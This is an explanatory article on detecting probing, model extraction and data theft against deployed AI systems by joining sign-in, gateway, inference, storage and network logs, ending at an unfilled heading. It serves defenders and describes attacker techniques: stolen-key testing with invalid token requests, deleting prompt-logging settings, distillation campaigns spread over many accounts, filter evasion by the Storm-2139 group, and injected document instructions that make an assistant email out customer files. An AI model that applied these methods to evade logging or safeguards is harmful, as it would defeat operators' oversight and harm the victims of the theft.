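# Correlating telemetry to detect probing, model extraction and data theft against deployed AI systems

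## The three threats and the records they leave

A deployed AI system is a model that people can use through a chat page, an application or a program that calls it over the internet. Telemetry is everything the system records as it runs, including sign-in logs, network logs and logs of model requests. Operators keep these records largely for billing and tracing faults, and security teams search them for attacks. Probing means sending queries or calls to learn what a system contains, permits or blocks, before or instead of ordinary use. Model extraction is the systematic querying of a model to copy its behaviour or recover its internals. Data theft, or exfiltration, is moving data out of a system without authorisation. A single step in any of these can look like ordinary work, so detection relies on correlation, which means joining records from different sources or accounts to find patterns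 that no single record shows.

### One request, stage by stage

Suppose an insurer has built its claims staff an assistant that runs on a commercial language model, and an adjuster asks the assistant to summarise a claim and email the summary to a colleague.

First, the adjuster signs in. The insurer's identity service checks the password, and perhaps a code from a phone, then records the account, time, network (IP) address, device and outcome. The assistant also has to identify itself to the company that runs the model. It sends an API key, a secret string that identifies the account making the call. The company checks the key and records which key it received, the IP address it came from and whether it was valid. The company also has a record from when somebody registered the account, with an email address, usually a payment card and sometimes a phone number.

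The request next reaches a gateway, a server in front of the model that rejects malformed calls and limits how much each account may send. Gateway logs record the time, request size, client software and status code for both successful and failed calls. The request then goes to the inference endpoint, the network address at which a deployed model receives requests and returns answers. The records kept here are specific to AI systems. They show which model ran and with what settings, how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) went in and out, when the work began and ended, and, if the operator keeps it, the text of the prompt and the answer. The times are useful even on their own. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) examines when each request starts on each key and when its answer finishes streaming, on the premise that a campaign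 spread over many accounts cannot easily avoid leaving that trace.

To summarise the claim, the assistant fetches the claim file from a retrieval store, a collection of documents that the application searches on the model's behalf. The store logs the search, the account behind it and the documents returned. To send the email, the model calls a tool, a function that lets it act on other software. The tool log records the function's name, the parameters (recipient, subject, text) and the result. The answer goes back to the adjuster, often through a filter that logs its decision. Both the answer and the email are egress, meaning traffic that leaves the system, and network logs record its destination, size in bytes and duration.

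The insurer holds the sign-in, retrieval and tool logs. The model company holds the record of the key check and the endpoint log, where hundreds of adjusters may appear as one busy account.

### Probing, extraction and exfiltration

Probing usually comes early and can involve very few calls. Somebody who finds a leaked API key might ask the provider which models the key can access, send a one-word prompt to each, and stop, making perhaps a dozen valid calls in total. A new customer testing an integration makes much the same calls.

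Extraction takes more queries. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it formally for an attacker who can query a private model M but not inspect it, with a budget that caps the number of queries. The attacker chooses prompts x₁ to x_N, records the answers M(x₁) to M(x_N), and trains a second model M′ on the pairs to minimize the sum of L(M′(xᵢ), M(xᵢ)) over all N prompts, where L measures how far the copy's answer is from the original's. For example, a firm that wanted a cheap contract reviewer could send 50,000 contract questions to an expensive model and train a small model to reproduce the answers.

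The survey splits the process into query generation, response collection and training of the copy. The attacker writes the prompts and trains the copy elsewhere, where the operator has no telemetry, so the evidence has to come from response collection, the only stage that touches the target's servers. Early methods needed millions of queries, according to Zhao and colleagues, but newer ones pick prompts that reveal more per query and so leave fewer records.

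Attackers may also try to recover a model's parameters or architecture from its answers. According to the survey, recovering all the parameters remains impractical for models with billions of them, but partial recovery is possible. The survey also extends the term "extraction" to retrieving memorised training text from a model and reconstructing the hidden instructions that an application gives it.

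Exfiltration can happen without using the model's answers. An intruder with an engineer's stolen password could copy a model's weight files, which hold the numbers that training produced, from cloud storage to an outside server. Data can also leave through an application. Hidden instructions in a claim document might cause the insurer's assistant to email customer files to a stranger.

Model extraction and weight theft can both deprive the owner of a model's commercial value, but they leave different records. In extraction, the attacker trains a copy on the model's answers, and the copy only approximates the original. The attacker collects those answers as a customer would, through the key check, the gateway and the endpoint. Only ordinary answers of ordinary size leave the system, so an operator who monitors only egress volume will probably miss extraction. Someone who steals the weight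 files has the model itself and may never have sent it a prompt, so monitoring prompts alone will miss the theft. The evidence is in sign-in records, storage-access logs and an unusual outflow of data.

### When distillation becomes an attack

The training step in extraction is called distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. AI laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic's announcement accusing three Chinese laboratories of covertly copying its Claude models, describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate method.

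The providers object to how the accused companies got the outputs and what they did with them. Anthropic alleges that the companies used fraudulent accounts, broke its terms of service and evaded its regional restrictions (it sells no commercial access in China) to acquire capabilities faster and more cheaply than by developing them. The NSA, CISA and the FBI took a similar position in a joint advisory of 8 September 2026. As SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) interprets the advisory, the agencies object to extraction on an industrial scale in violation of terms of use, not to distillation itself. According to the advisory, as quoted in Defense One (2026), the companies gained access through the providers' own APIs, remote cloud platforms, and third-party aggregators that automatically obscure information about the user.

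Lawfare uses "distillation attack" and "model extraction attack" interchangeably, which works well enough for these campaigns. The terms do differ in some cases, since a laboratory may distil its own model, which is not an attack, and an attacker can recover part of a model's architecture without distillation.

The text of a prompt seldom shows whether the sender had permission, who the sender really is, or what will happen to the answer. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), which tests monitors on campaigns spread over many accounts, acknowledges that a customer who benchmarks a model from ten accounts looks like a distiller to its monitor. False registration details and disguised locations are more likely to leave traces in account and network records, so detection teams have good reason to read those records alongside the prompts.

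### The threats in MITRE ATLAS

Security teams need common names for what they find. The public catalogue of attacks on AI systems is *ATLAS* (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, 2020), published by MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. The July 2026 edition lists 16 tactics, which are the aims an attacker may have at different stages (such as Reconnaissance, Discovery, Collection and Exfiltration), and numbered techniques for pursuing them. Each technique has a maturity label: "Feasible" if researchers have shown it can work, "Demonstrated" if somebody has carried it out on a realistic system, or "Realized" if attackers have used it in a real incident.

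| Threat | Technique | What the attacker does | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Active Scanning (AML.T0006) | Scans a system directly, for example for open ports or public chat agents | Realized |
| Probing | Discover AI Model Family (AML.T0014) | Works out from documents or answers what general type of model is running | Feasible |
| Probing | Discover LLM System Information (AML.T0069) | Seeks the system's hidden instructions, special characters and keywords | Demonstrated |
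| Probing | Cloud Service Discovery (AML.T0075) | Lists the cloud services and AI models within reach after gaining access | Realized |
| Probing | Discover AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0084) | Finds out which tools and services an agent can use, sometimes simply by asking it | Demonstrated |
| Extraction | Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002) | Collects answers through repeated queries and trains a copy offline | Realized |
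| Extraction | AI Service Proxies (AML.T0008.005) | Reaches the model through commercial resellers of access | Realized |
| Exfiltration | AI Artifact Collection (AML.T0035) | Gathers models, datasets and related telemetry | Realized |
| Exfiltration | Exfiltration via Cyber Means (AML.T0025) | Takes AI files out by conventional hacking methods | Realized |
| Exfiltration | Data from AI Services (AML.T0085) | Uses an organisation's own AI assistant to collect its private data | Demonstrated |
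| Exfiltration | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | Sends data out through a tool that can write, such as email | Realized |

ATLAS lists Extract AI Model under a broader technique, MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*, so an alert with an ATLAS "exfiltration" label may refer to someone copying a model through its answers without stealing a file. MITRE's *AI Intellectual Property Theft* likewise groups copying a model this way and stealing its files under one harm, since either gives the attacker unlimited use of the model without paying its owner. Stolen API keys fall under Valid Accounts (AML.T0012), a technique that can enable any of the three threats.

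ATLAS also lags slightly behind events. MITRE added AI Service Proxies on 30 March 2026, five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, which the entry cites. The entry describes proxy networks, which resell or relay access to a model through accounts they control. US agencies report that "transfer station" is another name for them. SecureWorld reports that when the agencies mapped the campaigns to ATLAS in September, they found four behaviours it still did not cover. One was the automatic cleaning of metadata, the descriptive details attached to each request. This makes correlation harder for defenders because it depends on those details.

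### Why one log is rarely enough

Anthropic's February announcement includes an example prompt that approximates those the company had seen in distillation campaigns. It begins "You are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge" and asks for insights grounded in real data and supported by complete and transparent reasoning. Written-out reasoning is valuable for training another model, but a careful analyst would also want it, and Anthropic acknowledges that the prompt may seem benign on its own.

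The campaign can be recognised by its repetition. Variations of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times, across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability. Any single account shows little evidence of this. Suppose 300 accounts send 30,000 variations over two weeks. Each account then sends about seven a day, which no sensible limit on requests would stop, and to a reviewer its history would look like that of a person with a lot of data to analyse.

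Pooling the prompts from all the accounts would reveal the common template, but ordinary users can also get the same template from a university course or a popular tutorial. Such resemblance between ordinary users who share a task or a script is called benign coordination. Payment and timing records help distinguish it from an attack, since students on the same course, for example, are unlikely to share a bank card. In one attack campaign, Anthropic found shared payment methods and coordinated timing alongside the identical patterns.

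*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* reports that monitors analysing each account separately caught essentially none of the campaigns spread across accounts. For campaigns whose prompts resembled a training dataset, a monitor that analysed accounts together caught them in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, with a false-alarm rate of about 2 per cent. The comparison is a little uneven because the per-account monitors ran on the weeks used for development and the cross-account monitor ran on held-out data. This should, if anything, have favoured the per-account monitors.

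Detecting the theft of model weights calls for combining storage, sign-in and network logs. A storage log may show a service account reading weight files, which happens whenever a server restarts. A sign-in log may show an engineer at an unfamiliar address, and a network log may show a large upload. Each event has an everyday explanation on its own. But if the engineer's session started the read, and the upload followed within the hour from the same machine, the events are hard to explain as routine activity.

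### Counting a detector's errors

Conclusions drawn from joined records can still be wrong, and three measures describe how often. For example, suppose 20 of 1,000 accounts belong to an extraction campaign and the other 980 are harmless. A detector flags 67 of the 1,000.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign accounts | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless accounts | 49 | 931 | 980 |

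The detection rate is the share of real attacks that the detector flags, here 18 of 20, or 90 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real attacks, here 18 of 67, or about 27 per cent. Even with the low false-positive rate, a reviewer would close nearly three in four alerts as harmless, because harmless cases far outnumber attacks.

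Published results seldom include all three. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* cites a provider whose classifiers ban distillation accounts with a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent. That rate is low, but it doesn't show how many campaigns went unnoticed or what share of the banned accounts were innocent. The 86 to 100 per cent above is also a share of weeks, and a monitor that detects a campaign in nine weeks out of ten may still identify only some of the accounts taking part.

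## Choosing what to log and joining the records

A detector can only use details that the operator logged at the time, such as which network a request came from, so the operator has to choose fields before knowing which attack will come. The table below lists a reasonable minimum.

| Source | Field | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Account creation: time, email, phone, network address | Finding accounts that somebody registered in a batch |
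| Identity | Sign-ins: time, address, device, success or failure | Tying a person to a session and noticing an unfamiliar place |
| Identity | Key creation: owner, time, key identifier, permissions | Tracing a model call back to an account |
| Identity | Payment: a token that stands for the card or bank account | Finding accounts with a common payer |
| Identity | Device: a browser or machine identifier | Recognising a machine that returns under another account |
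| Infrastructure | Cloud audit events: who did what, from where | Reconstructing administrative steps, such as a new permission |
| Infrastructure | Network flows: both addresses, start, end, bytes each way | Measuring how much data left and where it went |
| Infrastructure | Storage reads: reader, file, time | Seeing who opened weight files or customer documents |
| Inference | Key and model | Grouping requests by account and spotting a tour of many models |
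| Inference | Token counts, in and out | Measuring how much text an account has collected |
| Inference | Arrival time and time of the last byte | Ordering requests and seeing which ones overlapped |
| Inference | Refusals | Finding repeated attempts to learn what the system blocks |
| Inference | Tool calls: name, parameters, result | Tracing data that left through a tool such as email |
| Inference | Prompt hash or embedding | Finding repeated or similar prompts without keeping the text |

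Some of these fields are dangerous to store as they arrive. Many API keys grant access on their own, so anyone who stole a log of them could get into every account listed. The operator should log a separate key identifier instead. Payment processors usually supply a token that stays the same for the same card and cannot be used to make purchases. Logging that token is enough to find accounts with a common payer.

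Not all refusals are easy to count. When a separate safety filter blocks a request, it leaves a clear log entry. Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud division AWS for running models from several companies, can log the filter's decision, the category (violence, for example) and its confidence, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. But a model may also decline in its own words, and the log entry may then look the same as one for a completed answer. To count those refusals, the operator needs to run a classifier on the answers.

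The time an answer ends helps later to link accounts by their timing, but it is easy to overlook because it isn't used for billing. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* assumes a provider that logs the key, the arrival time, when the model finished generating and when the last byte left the server. A cloud customer gets fewer timestamps. Bedrock's log of model calls, for example, has only one, for when the caller made the request. For streamed answers, which reach the user piece by piece, AWS's audit log adds a second event after the stream finishes. The time of that event, given to the second in AWS's sample, serves as a rough end time.

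### Logging standards and cloud defaults

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives telemetry from different companies' software a common format. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets standard names for the details of a model call (a "span" is the record of one operation). These details include the model requested, the model that answered, the token counts, the reason the model stopped, and identifiers for the response, the conversation and each tool call. The application that calls the model produces these records, so in the insurer's case, the insurer would hold them, not the model company.

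The conventions are still in development, and field names change. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a newer list, adds fields for how long the first piece of a streamed answer took to arrive and how many tokens were used for reasoning. It also replaces gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens with gen_ai.usage.input_tokens. After a software update, a saved search for the old name will keep running but find nothing, which an analyst could mistake for a lack of activity.

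By default, OpenTelemetry leaves out prompts, answers and system instructions because they are sensitive and often large. The cloud companies have similar defaults, with gaps that matter for detection. AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, is on from the day a customer opens an account and records the caller, key identifier, network address and client software for ordinary model calls. To keep an ongoing record rather than just recent events, the customer has to set up a "trail" that delivers the log to storage. The text of prompts and answers goes to a separate invocation log, which is off by default (AWS, *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*).

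CloudTrail also leaves out high-volume operations, which AWS calls data events, unless the customer enables them and pays extra. On Bedrock these include calls to agents, searches of a document store and safety-filter decisions. Reads of files in S3, Amazon's storage service, are also data events, according to AWS's *What are the differences between data events and management events in CloudTrail?*. A default trail would therefore hold no record of someone copying a model's weight file out of S3.

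Tool calls have a similar gap. Customers who route an agent's tool calls through AWS's gateway have to turn on logging for them (AWS, *Enabling CloudTrail Data Event Logging for Gateway*). Even then, AWS redacts the contents of requests and responses from the log entries (AWS, *Understanding Gateway CloudTrail Events*). An investigator would need the application's own tool log to find out, for example, which address an agent emailed.

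Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service automatically collects performance metrics and a log of administrative operations. It does not store the more detailed resource logs until the customer creates a diagnostic setting, according to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI*. Those logs omit inputs and outputs, and Elastic's *Azure OpenAI Integration* directs customers who want to record them to put an API gateway in front of the service. Google does not log requests and responses until the customer configures logging, according to Google Cloud's *Log and share requests and responses*.

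By default, AWS logs record which key called a model and from where, but not the prompt, the documents the assistant fetched or any reads of the weight files.

### Joining the records step by step

The most reliable way to join two records is by an identifier they share. CloudTrail entries and Bedrock invocation logs both carry a request identifier, so an analyst can link the network address and client software in CloudTrail to the prompt and token counts in the invocation log. A few test calls will show whether the identifiers match on every route the application uses. A conversation identifier groups the requests in one session, and a tool-call identifier links the model's request for a tool to the tool's result.

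Streamed answers need an extra match because CloudTrail adds a second event when the stream ends. This event has its own request identifier, and its parentRequestId field holds the identifier of the original call. In AWS's example, the second event supplies the token counts, 18,694 in and 356 out, which were not available when the call began. It repeats the caller, address and client software of the original, so an analyst who counts both events as calls will double the apparent volume. If the trail also records Bedrock's data events, it receives a copy of both events, which makes four entries for one call. Analysts need to remove these duplicates before counting calls.

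The next step is to map each key to an account. This takes a table of key identifiers, their owners, and the dates each key started and stopped working. The lookup should return the owner at the time of the request, because staff leave and teams hand keys over. On Bedrock, the identity field also contains a role name and a session name. If an application uses one role for all its users, the field identifies the application but not the individual user. The application can add a pseudonymous user number in Bedrock's optional request metadata. According to AWS, this is the only field in the record that the caller supplies, so it is of little use as evidence unless the customer is cooperative.

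The third step is to align the clocks. The analyst converts all times to one time zone, then measures how far off each source's clock is, for instance by sending a marked test request and comparing the times in each log. The analyst also checks which moment each timestamp records. Bedrock's invocation log gives the time of the call, whereas Google Cloud describes its logging_time as roughly when the response returns. A call made at 12:00:00 that took 40 seconds to answer would be logged at 12:00:00 by Amazon and at about 12:00:40 by Google. Google's record includes the latency, so subtracting it gives an approximate start time. CloudTrail's files are in no particular order, so the analyst has to sort the records after correcting the times.

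Some records share no identifier. A network flow has addresses and byte counts but no request number, and a sign-in precedes any key it leads to. The analyst can instead match such records on an account or address and accept only events that fall within a time window. If unrelated events arrive at a rate of λ per second and the window lasts w seconds, about λ × w will fall inside it by chance. For a server that opens two outbound connections a second, a 30-second window contains about 60 unrelated connections and a one-second window about two. But a one-second window is too short if the clocks differ by three seconds. The window should be slightly longer than the remaining clock error plus the normal delay between the two events. Matching on destination or byte count can narrow the candidates further.

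Two records that share a request identifier are almost certainly related, but a match on time only suggests that they are. Storing the type of match with each link is worthwhile because a reviewer may later have to decide whether to suspend a customer based on that link.

### Four records, one timeline

Suppose the insurer's assistant runs on Bedrock with full logging, and its sign-in service uses local time, one hour ahead of UTC, on a clock that is 40 seconds fast.

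| Record | Time as logged | Corrected time (UTC) | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in log | 10:02:50 | 09:02:10 | Account d.reyes signs in from 198.51.100.7 on a new device |
| Cloud audit log | 09:06:15 | 09:06:15 | d.reyes creates key K7 from 198.51.100.7 |
| Cloud audit log | 09:14:02 | 09:14:02 | K7 calls a model from 203.0.113.50, request R81 |
| Invocation log | 09:14:02 | 09:14:02 | R81 sends 18,000 tokens, including 12 claim files, and receives 4,000 |

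The request identifier R81 joins the bottom two rows exactly. The key identifier K7 links the model call to the key's creation. The sign-in has neither identifier, so the account name, the shared address and a gap of about four minutes link it to the key's creation. Without the clock correction, the sign-in would appear almost 49 minutes after the model call.

In time order, the records show that someone signed in on a new device, created a key and, within 12 minutes, used it from a second network to process customer files. This could be a thief with an engineer's password, or the engineer using a new laptop to install a program on a cloud server. The timeline doesn't show which, but it gives the reviewer a reason to find out who controls 203.0.113.50. Neither log alone would have given that reason, because the sign-in log has no model calls and the invocation log has no network addresses.

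### What breaks the join

An office, university or mobile network can put thousands of people behind one IP address, so joining records by address can link accounts that have nothing else in common. One remedy is to give an address less weight the more accounts normally use it, so that two accounts on a home connection count as a much stronger lead than two on a campus network.

Aggregators cause the opposite problem by merging many users into one apparent customer. They send requests under their own keys, and some remove the details that would identify the user. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* notes that the provider sees keys but not the client programs behind them. The provider can ask aggregators to pass on a pseudonymous number for each user, but it has to trust them to report these numbers honestly.

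It is also normal for one account to use many addresses. A phone moves between home and mobile networks, and a program on rented cloud servers may get a new address each time it starts. A stolen key adds more addresses to its owner's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group who stole AI API keys during several intrusions and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their calls would all have carried a valid key. An analyst who treated each address as a separate user might see several unremarkable users. Linking the key to its owner, and the owner to their usual networks, gives the analyst a chance of noticing the intruder.

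Missing logs are the hardest failure to notice. Bedrock's invocation log currently captures calls through the bedrock-runtime endpoint but not through the service's other endpoint, bedrock-mantle. According to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*, those calls still leave audit events by default, so an analyst can see that they happened but not what they contained. Bedrock also stores any request or response body over 100 kB in a separate file, which a search of the log entries alone would miss. Google does not record request-response pairs over 10 MB.

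Google lets customers save storage by logging only a fraction of requests. If a customer logs a random 10 per cent, the chance of missing every call in a 12-call probe is 0.9¹², or about 28 per cent. The chance of logging both of two related requests is only 1 per cent. Sampling is adequate for estimating how much an account uses a service, but it makes most joins between requests impossible.

Providers sometimes change their logs without notice. *Bedrock Slip*, by the cloud security company Sysdig, reports that in July 2024 CloudTrail changed how it recorded certain failed Bedrock calls. Sysdig raised the logging behaviour with AWS, which said in November that it was intended but not yet documented. In the meantime, a rule that counted failed calls could have stopped working without any error. The simplest protection is to send a known test request through every route each day and check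 that it appears in every log.

An intruder with administrative access can also switch off the invocation log or redirect it. detection.fyi's rule *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* raises an alert when anybody deletes or overwrites the logging configuration. The change appears in the audit log, which is separate from the invocation log. Administrators also make such changes for good reasons, so the alert needs checking against planned work.

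### Full prompts, hashes or embeddings

The full text of prompts is best for an investigation because a reviewer can read what somebody asked. It is also the most intrusive data to keep, because prompts can contain medical details, unreleased code and passwords that users pasted by mistake. OpenTelemetry suggests three arrangements: record no content, which is the default; record it in the telemetry itself, which suits testing environments; or store it separately and put only a reference in the log. It recommends separate storage for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data. Analysts can then join and count requests without permission to read the prompts.

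A hash is a short code that a program computes from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, so an operator can find identical prompts even after discarding the text. Changing one character gives an unrelated hash, so hashes miss the kind of campaign that Anthropic described in February, which used thousands of variations on one template. Hashes also don't fully hide the prompts, because anyone who can guess a prompt can compute its hash and look for a match. Mixing in a secret key limits this to people who have the key.

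An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. It can group reworded prompts, which makes it more useful for detecting extraction. It also retains much of the text's meaning, and someone with the right model may be able to recover part of the wording, so stored embeddings need nearly the same protection as the prompts. Small embedding models often read only the first few hundred tokens, so the operator has to choose which part of a long prompt to embed. The user's latest message is usually more informative than the instructions an application repeats every time.

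Storage needs differ widely. An embedding of 384 numbers at 4 bytes each takes 1,536 bytes. The table is based on 100 million queries a day and about four bytes of text per token. Its longest prompt is the same size as the streamed request in AWS's example.

| What the operator keeps | Per query | Per day | Over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit hash | 32 bytes | 3.2 GB | 96 GB |
| 384-number embedding | 1,536 bytes | 154 GB | 4.6 TB |
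| Full prompt of 100 tokens | 400 bytes | 40 GB | 1.2 TB |
| Full prompt of 18,694 tokens | 75 kB | 7.5 TB | 224 TB |

An embedding takes almost four times as much space as a short chat message and about a fiftieth as much as a long agent prompt. For a service that gets mostly short questions, privacy and ease of comparison are better reasons to keep embeddings than saving disk space. The 154 GB of embeddings a day is modest for a company that serves 100 million queries a day, although computing them takes additional processing.

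A sensible compromise is to keep keys, times and token counts for months, hashes and embeddings for some weeks, and full text for a short period under tight access controls. These retention periods limit what the operator can detect. A 30-day store would hold at most a third of the prompts from a campaign that runs slowly over 90 days.

### Retention limits and zero data retention

Anthropic retains data from its most capable models for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, current to November 2026, applies this minimum by default to the Fable and Mythos models on every platform that offers them, because some misuse is detectable only across many requests. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. Anthropic deletes the data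 automatically after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. By default, no employee can read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers handles any human review, and a log that they cannot alter records each access.

Some customers, such as banks and law firms, cannot easily accept this, and many have contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider keeps neither prompts nor responses once it has processed a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the existing safety systems that work under such contracts assess each interaction individually. The provider then cannot join content across requests. The promise covers prompts and responses, so some account and usage records may remain, and a provider that bills by the token needs at least those. Hashes and embeddings derive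 from the prompt, so an operator should check the contract before treating them as metadata.

Both companies have proposed ways to restore some of the correlation. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Private Safety Processing looks for patterns across related interactions and sends the company a narrowly defined safety signal without the underlying text. The data can stay on the customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI can store it under encryption keys the customer controls.

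Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar design, announced in September 2026 and due for phased release from the autumn. Customers can keep the activity data in their own cloud storage under their own keys. Automated systems check a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, including signs of stolen credentials, and flags go directly to the customer's staff. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention.

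Sending flags to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. An insurer whose key has leaked wants to know, and its staff can tell whether a new server belongs to an engineer or a thief. Sending flags works less well for extraction, because the account holder may be the one copying the model. For customers on the temporary zero-retention arrangement, Anthropic says its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic, although it has no stored prompts from these customers to compare.

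## Detecting reconnaissance and the testing of stolen keys

Someone who steals an API key usually has to find out what it gives access to before using or selling it. The thief may not know which models the key works with, what its spending limit is, or whether anybody is recording the prompts. The thief can find out with a few calls, but the key's owner rarely needs to make those calls, so they stand out in the cloud audit log. Other people probe the model itself, for example by repeatedly trying to obtain its hidden instructions or learn what it refuses. That activity appears mostly in the endpoint and filter logs.

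### How thieves test a key

Sysdig, whose researchers coined the term "LLMjacking" in May 2024, defines it as the unauthorised use of cloud-hosted language models through stolen credentials, APIs or exposed endpoints. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes the first case, in which intruders broke into a server running an outdated version of Laravel, a framework for building websites, and took cloud credentials from it. Their script could check credentials against ten AI services, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon, without running a real prompt.

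On Amazon Bedrock, the intruders asked a model for an answer of minus one tokens. Bedrock returned a validation error, so they knew the key had permission to call the model and the model was enabled. A key without permission would have produced an "access denied" error. Since a rejected call generates no text, an alarm based on spending or token counts would not have gone off.

The intruders also read Bedrock's logging settings, which show whether the customer is storing prompts and answers. The attack traffic matched a program called OAI Reverse Proxy, which lets many users share a pool of keys. According to Brucato, the program's stated policy is to avoid any AWS key with logging enabled. Turning on prompt logging may therefore make a stolen key less attractive to some buyers.

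Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) described bolder methods. Intruders listed the available models, checked which ones the account could use, and tried to enable others. Some deleted the prompt-logging configuration instead of just reading it. CloudTrail still recorded the deletion and the calls that followed.

Sysdig counted more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock over several months, 61,000 of them in three hours on 11 July 2024. About 99 per cent were requests to generate text. The preparatory calls made up at most about 1 per cent, too few to notice on a chart of total traffic, so an analyst has to search for them by name.

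Brucato's report includes a detection rule for Falco, an open-source security tool. The rule flags any validation error from InvokeModel, which was then the main Bedrock command for running a model. This simple rule would have caught the request for minus one tokens, but it would also flag a developer's typo. It would miss calls to Converse, a newer Bedrock command that attackers began using within 30 days of its announcement, because those calls do not create InvokeModel entries. A rule like this needs retesting whenever the provider adds a command or changes how it logs errors.

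### Storm-2139

Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139 shows what can happen when nobody notices stolen keys being tested. According to *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of the group collected customers' credentials from public sources, used them to access AI services, and resold that access. Some members built the tools and others supplied them to buyers, who made images that Microsoft prohibits, including sexual images of celebrities.

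Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) says that the company discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' API keys to generate prohibited content. It learned that the keys were stolen only after investigating. Microsoft's abuse monitoring assesses how often harmful content appears in a customer's prompts and answers and how severe it is, so it can detect a thief who breaks the content rules. But the complaint also describes three users who gained access unlawfully and did not appear to generate anything prohibited, and content monitoring alone would have been unlikely to find them.

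The group's image tool reported when Microsoft's service had rejected a prompt, and its proxy server logged the filter results. Microsoft alleges that these features, combined with access through stolen keys, let the defendants work out how to get around the filters. To detect this, an operator could search its logs for a key that starts calling from an unfamiliar network and then triggers the content filter far more often than before.

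### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Attackers have since automated the search for access. Between December 2025 and January 2026, decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions against exposed AI systems, or 972 a day, Techzine reported. Pillar Security discovered the campaign and named it Operation Bizarre Bazaar. Scanners looked for exposed endpoints, and the people behind the campaign checked that the endpoints worked and sold access to them.

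Some of these servers don't require a key. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, accepts requests without authentication by default. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) cites a count of roughly 175,000 Ollama servers exposed to the internet. On one that Sysdig was watching, an intruder's tool requested at least seven models by name, including commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that Ollama cannot serve. A request for a model that a server has never hosted is a good sign of an intruder, although a misconfigured application can also send one. Because there is no sign-in or key, the operator can examine only the requests and the network address they came from.

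Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on break-ins that its Mandiant division investigated. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several of them, the intruders switched on AI services the victim had never used. One victim's account made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, or over 17 a second, so a daily report of unusual activity would come too late. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that total charges reached $1 million at some organisations before they revoked the access.

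One intruder kept creating and deleting service accounts, which are accounts used by programs instead of people. An account that exists for an hour has no history to compare with its present behaviour. A detector can instead compare the activity with the history of the cloud project that owns the accounts, or of whoever created them.

Besides being resold, stolen keys power an automated hacking tool that criminals sell on forums, according to findings from the security company Bitsight reported in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026). Misuse is not always fast, since the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates mentioned earlier used one stolen key for about three weeks.

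### Signals that a key is in new hands

Most of the useful signals from these cases are in the audit log. Each of them also has an everyday cause.

| Signal | What a thief may be doing | Common harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Listing models or checking their availability | Finding out what the key can reach | A new application starting up, or an inventory script |
| Invalid requests to several models or regions | Testing access without paying for answers | A fault after a software update |
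| Reading the logging settings | Checking whether anybody will see the prompts | A compliance scanner |
| Deleting the logging settings | Hiding the prompts | Planned maintenance |
| First call from a new network | Using the key from another machine | A new laptop or cloud server |
| First use of a model, region or AI service | Looking for expensive models or unused allowance | A product launch |
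| Request for a model the server has never hosted | Running a general-purpose tool against any server that answers | A wrong setting in an application |

Google advises treating any unauthorised activation of a language-model service as a critical incident, according to Sugue. This works well in a company that has never used such a service, because there is almost no legitimate activity to confuse with an attack. It's harder in a company where engineers try a new model every week, unless they have to register their experiments first.

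A "new" network can mean a new address or a new network operator. Cloud servers and phones change address often, so an exact match on the address would raise an alarm nearly every day. Comparing the operator (such as a broadband company or cloud provider) with those the owner has used in the past 90 days raises far fewer alarms, but it misses a thief who rents a server from the same cloud provider as the victim.

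### Probing what the model will reveal or refuse

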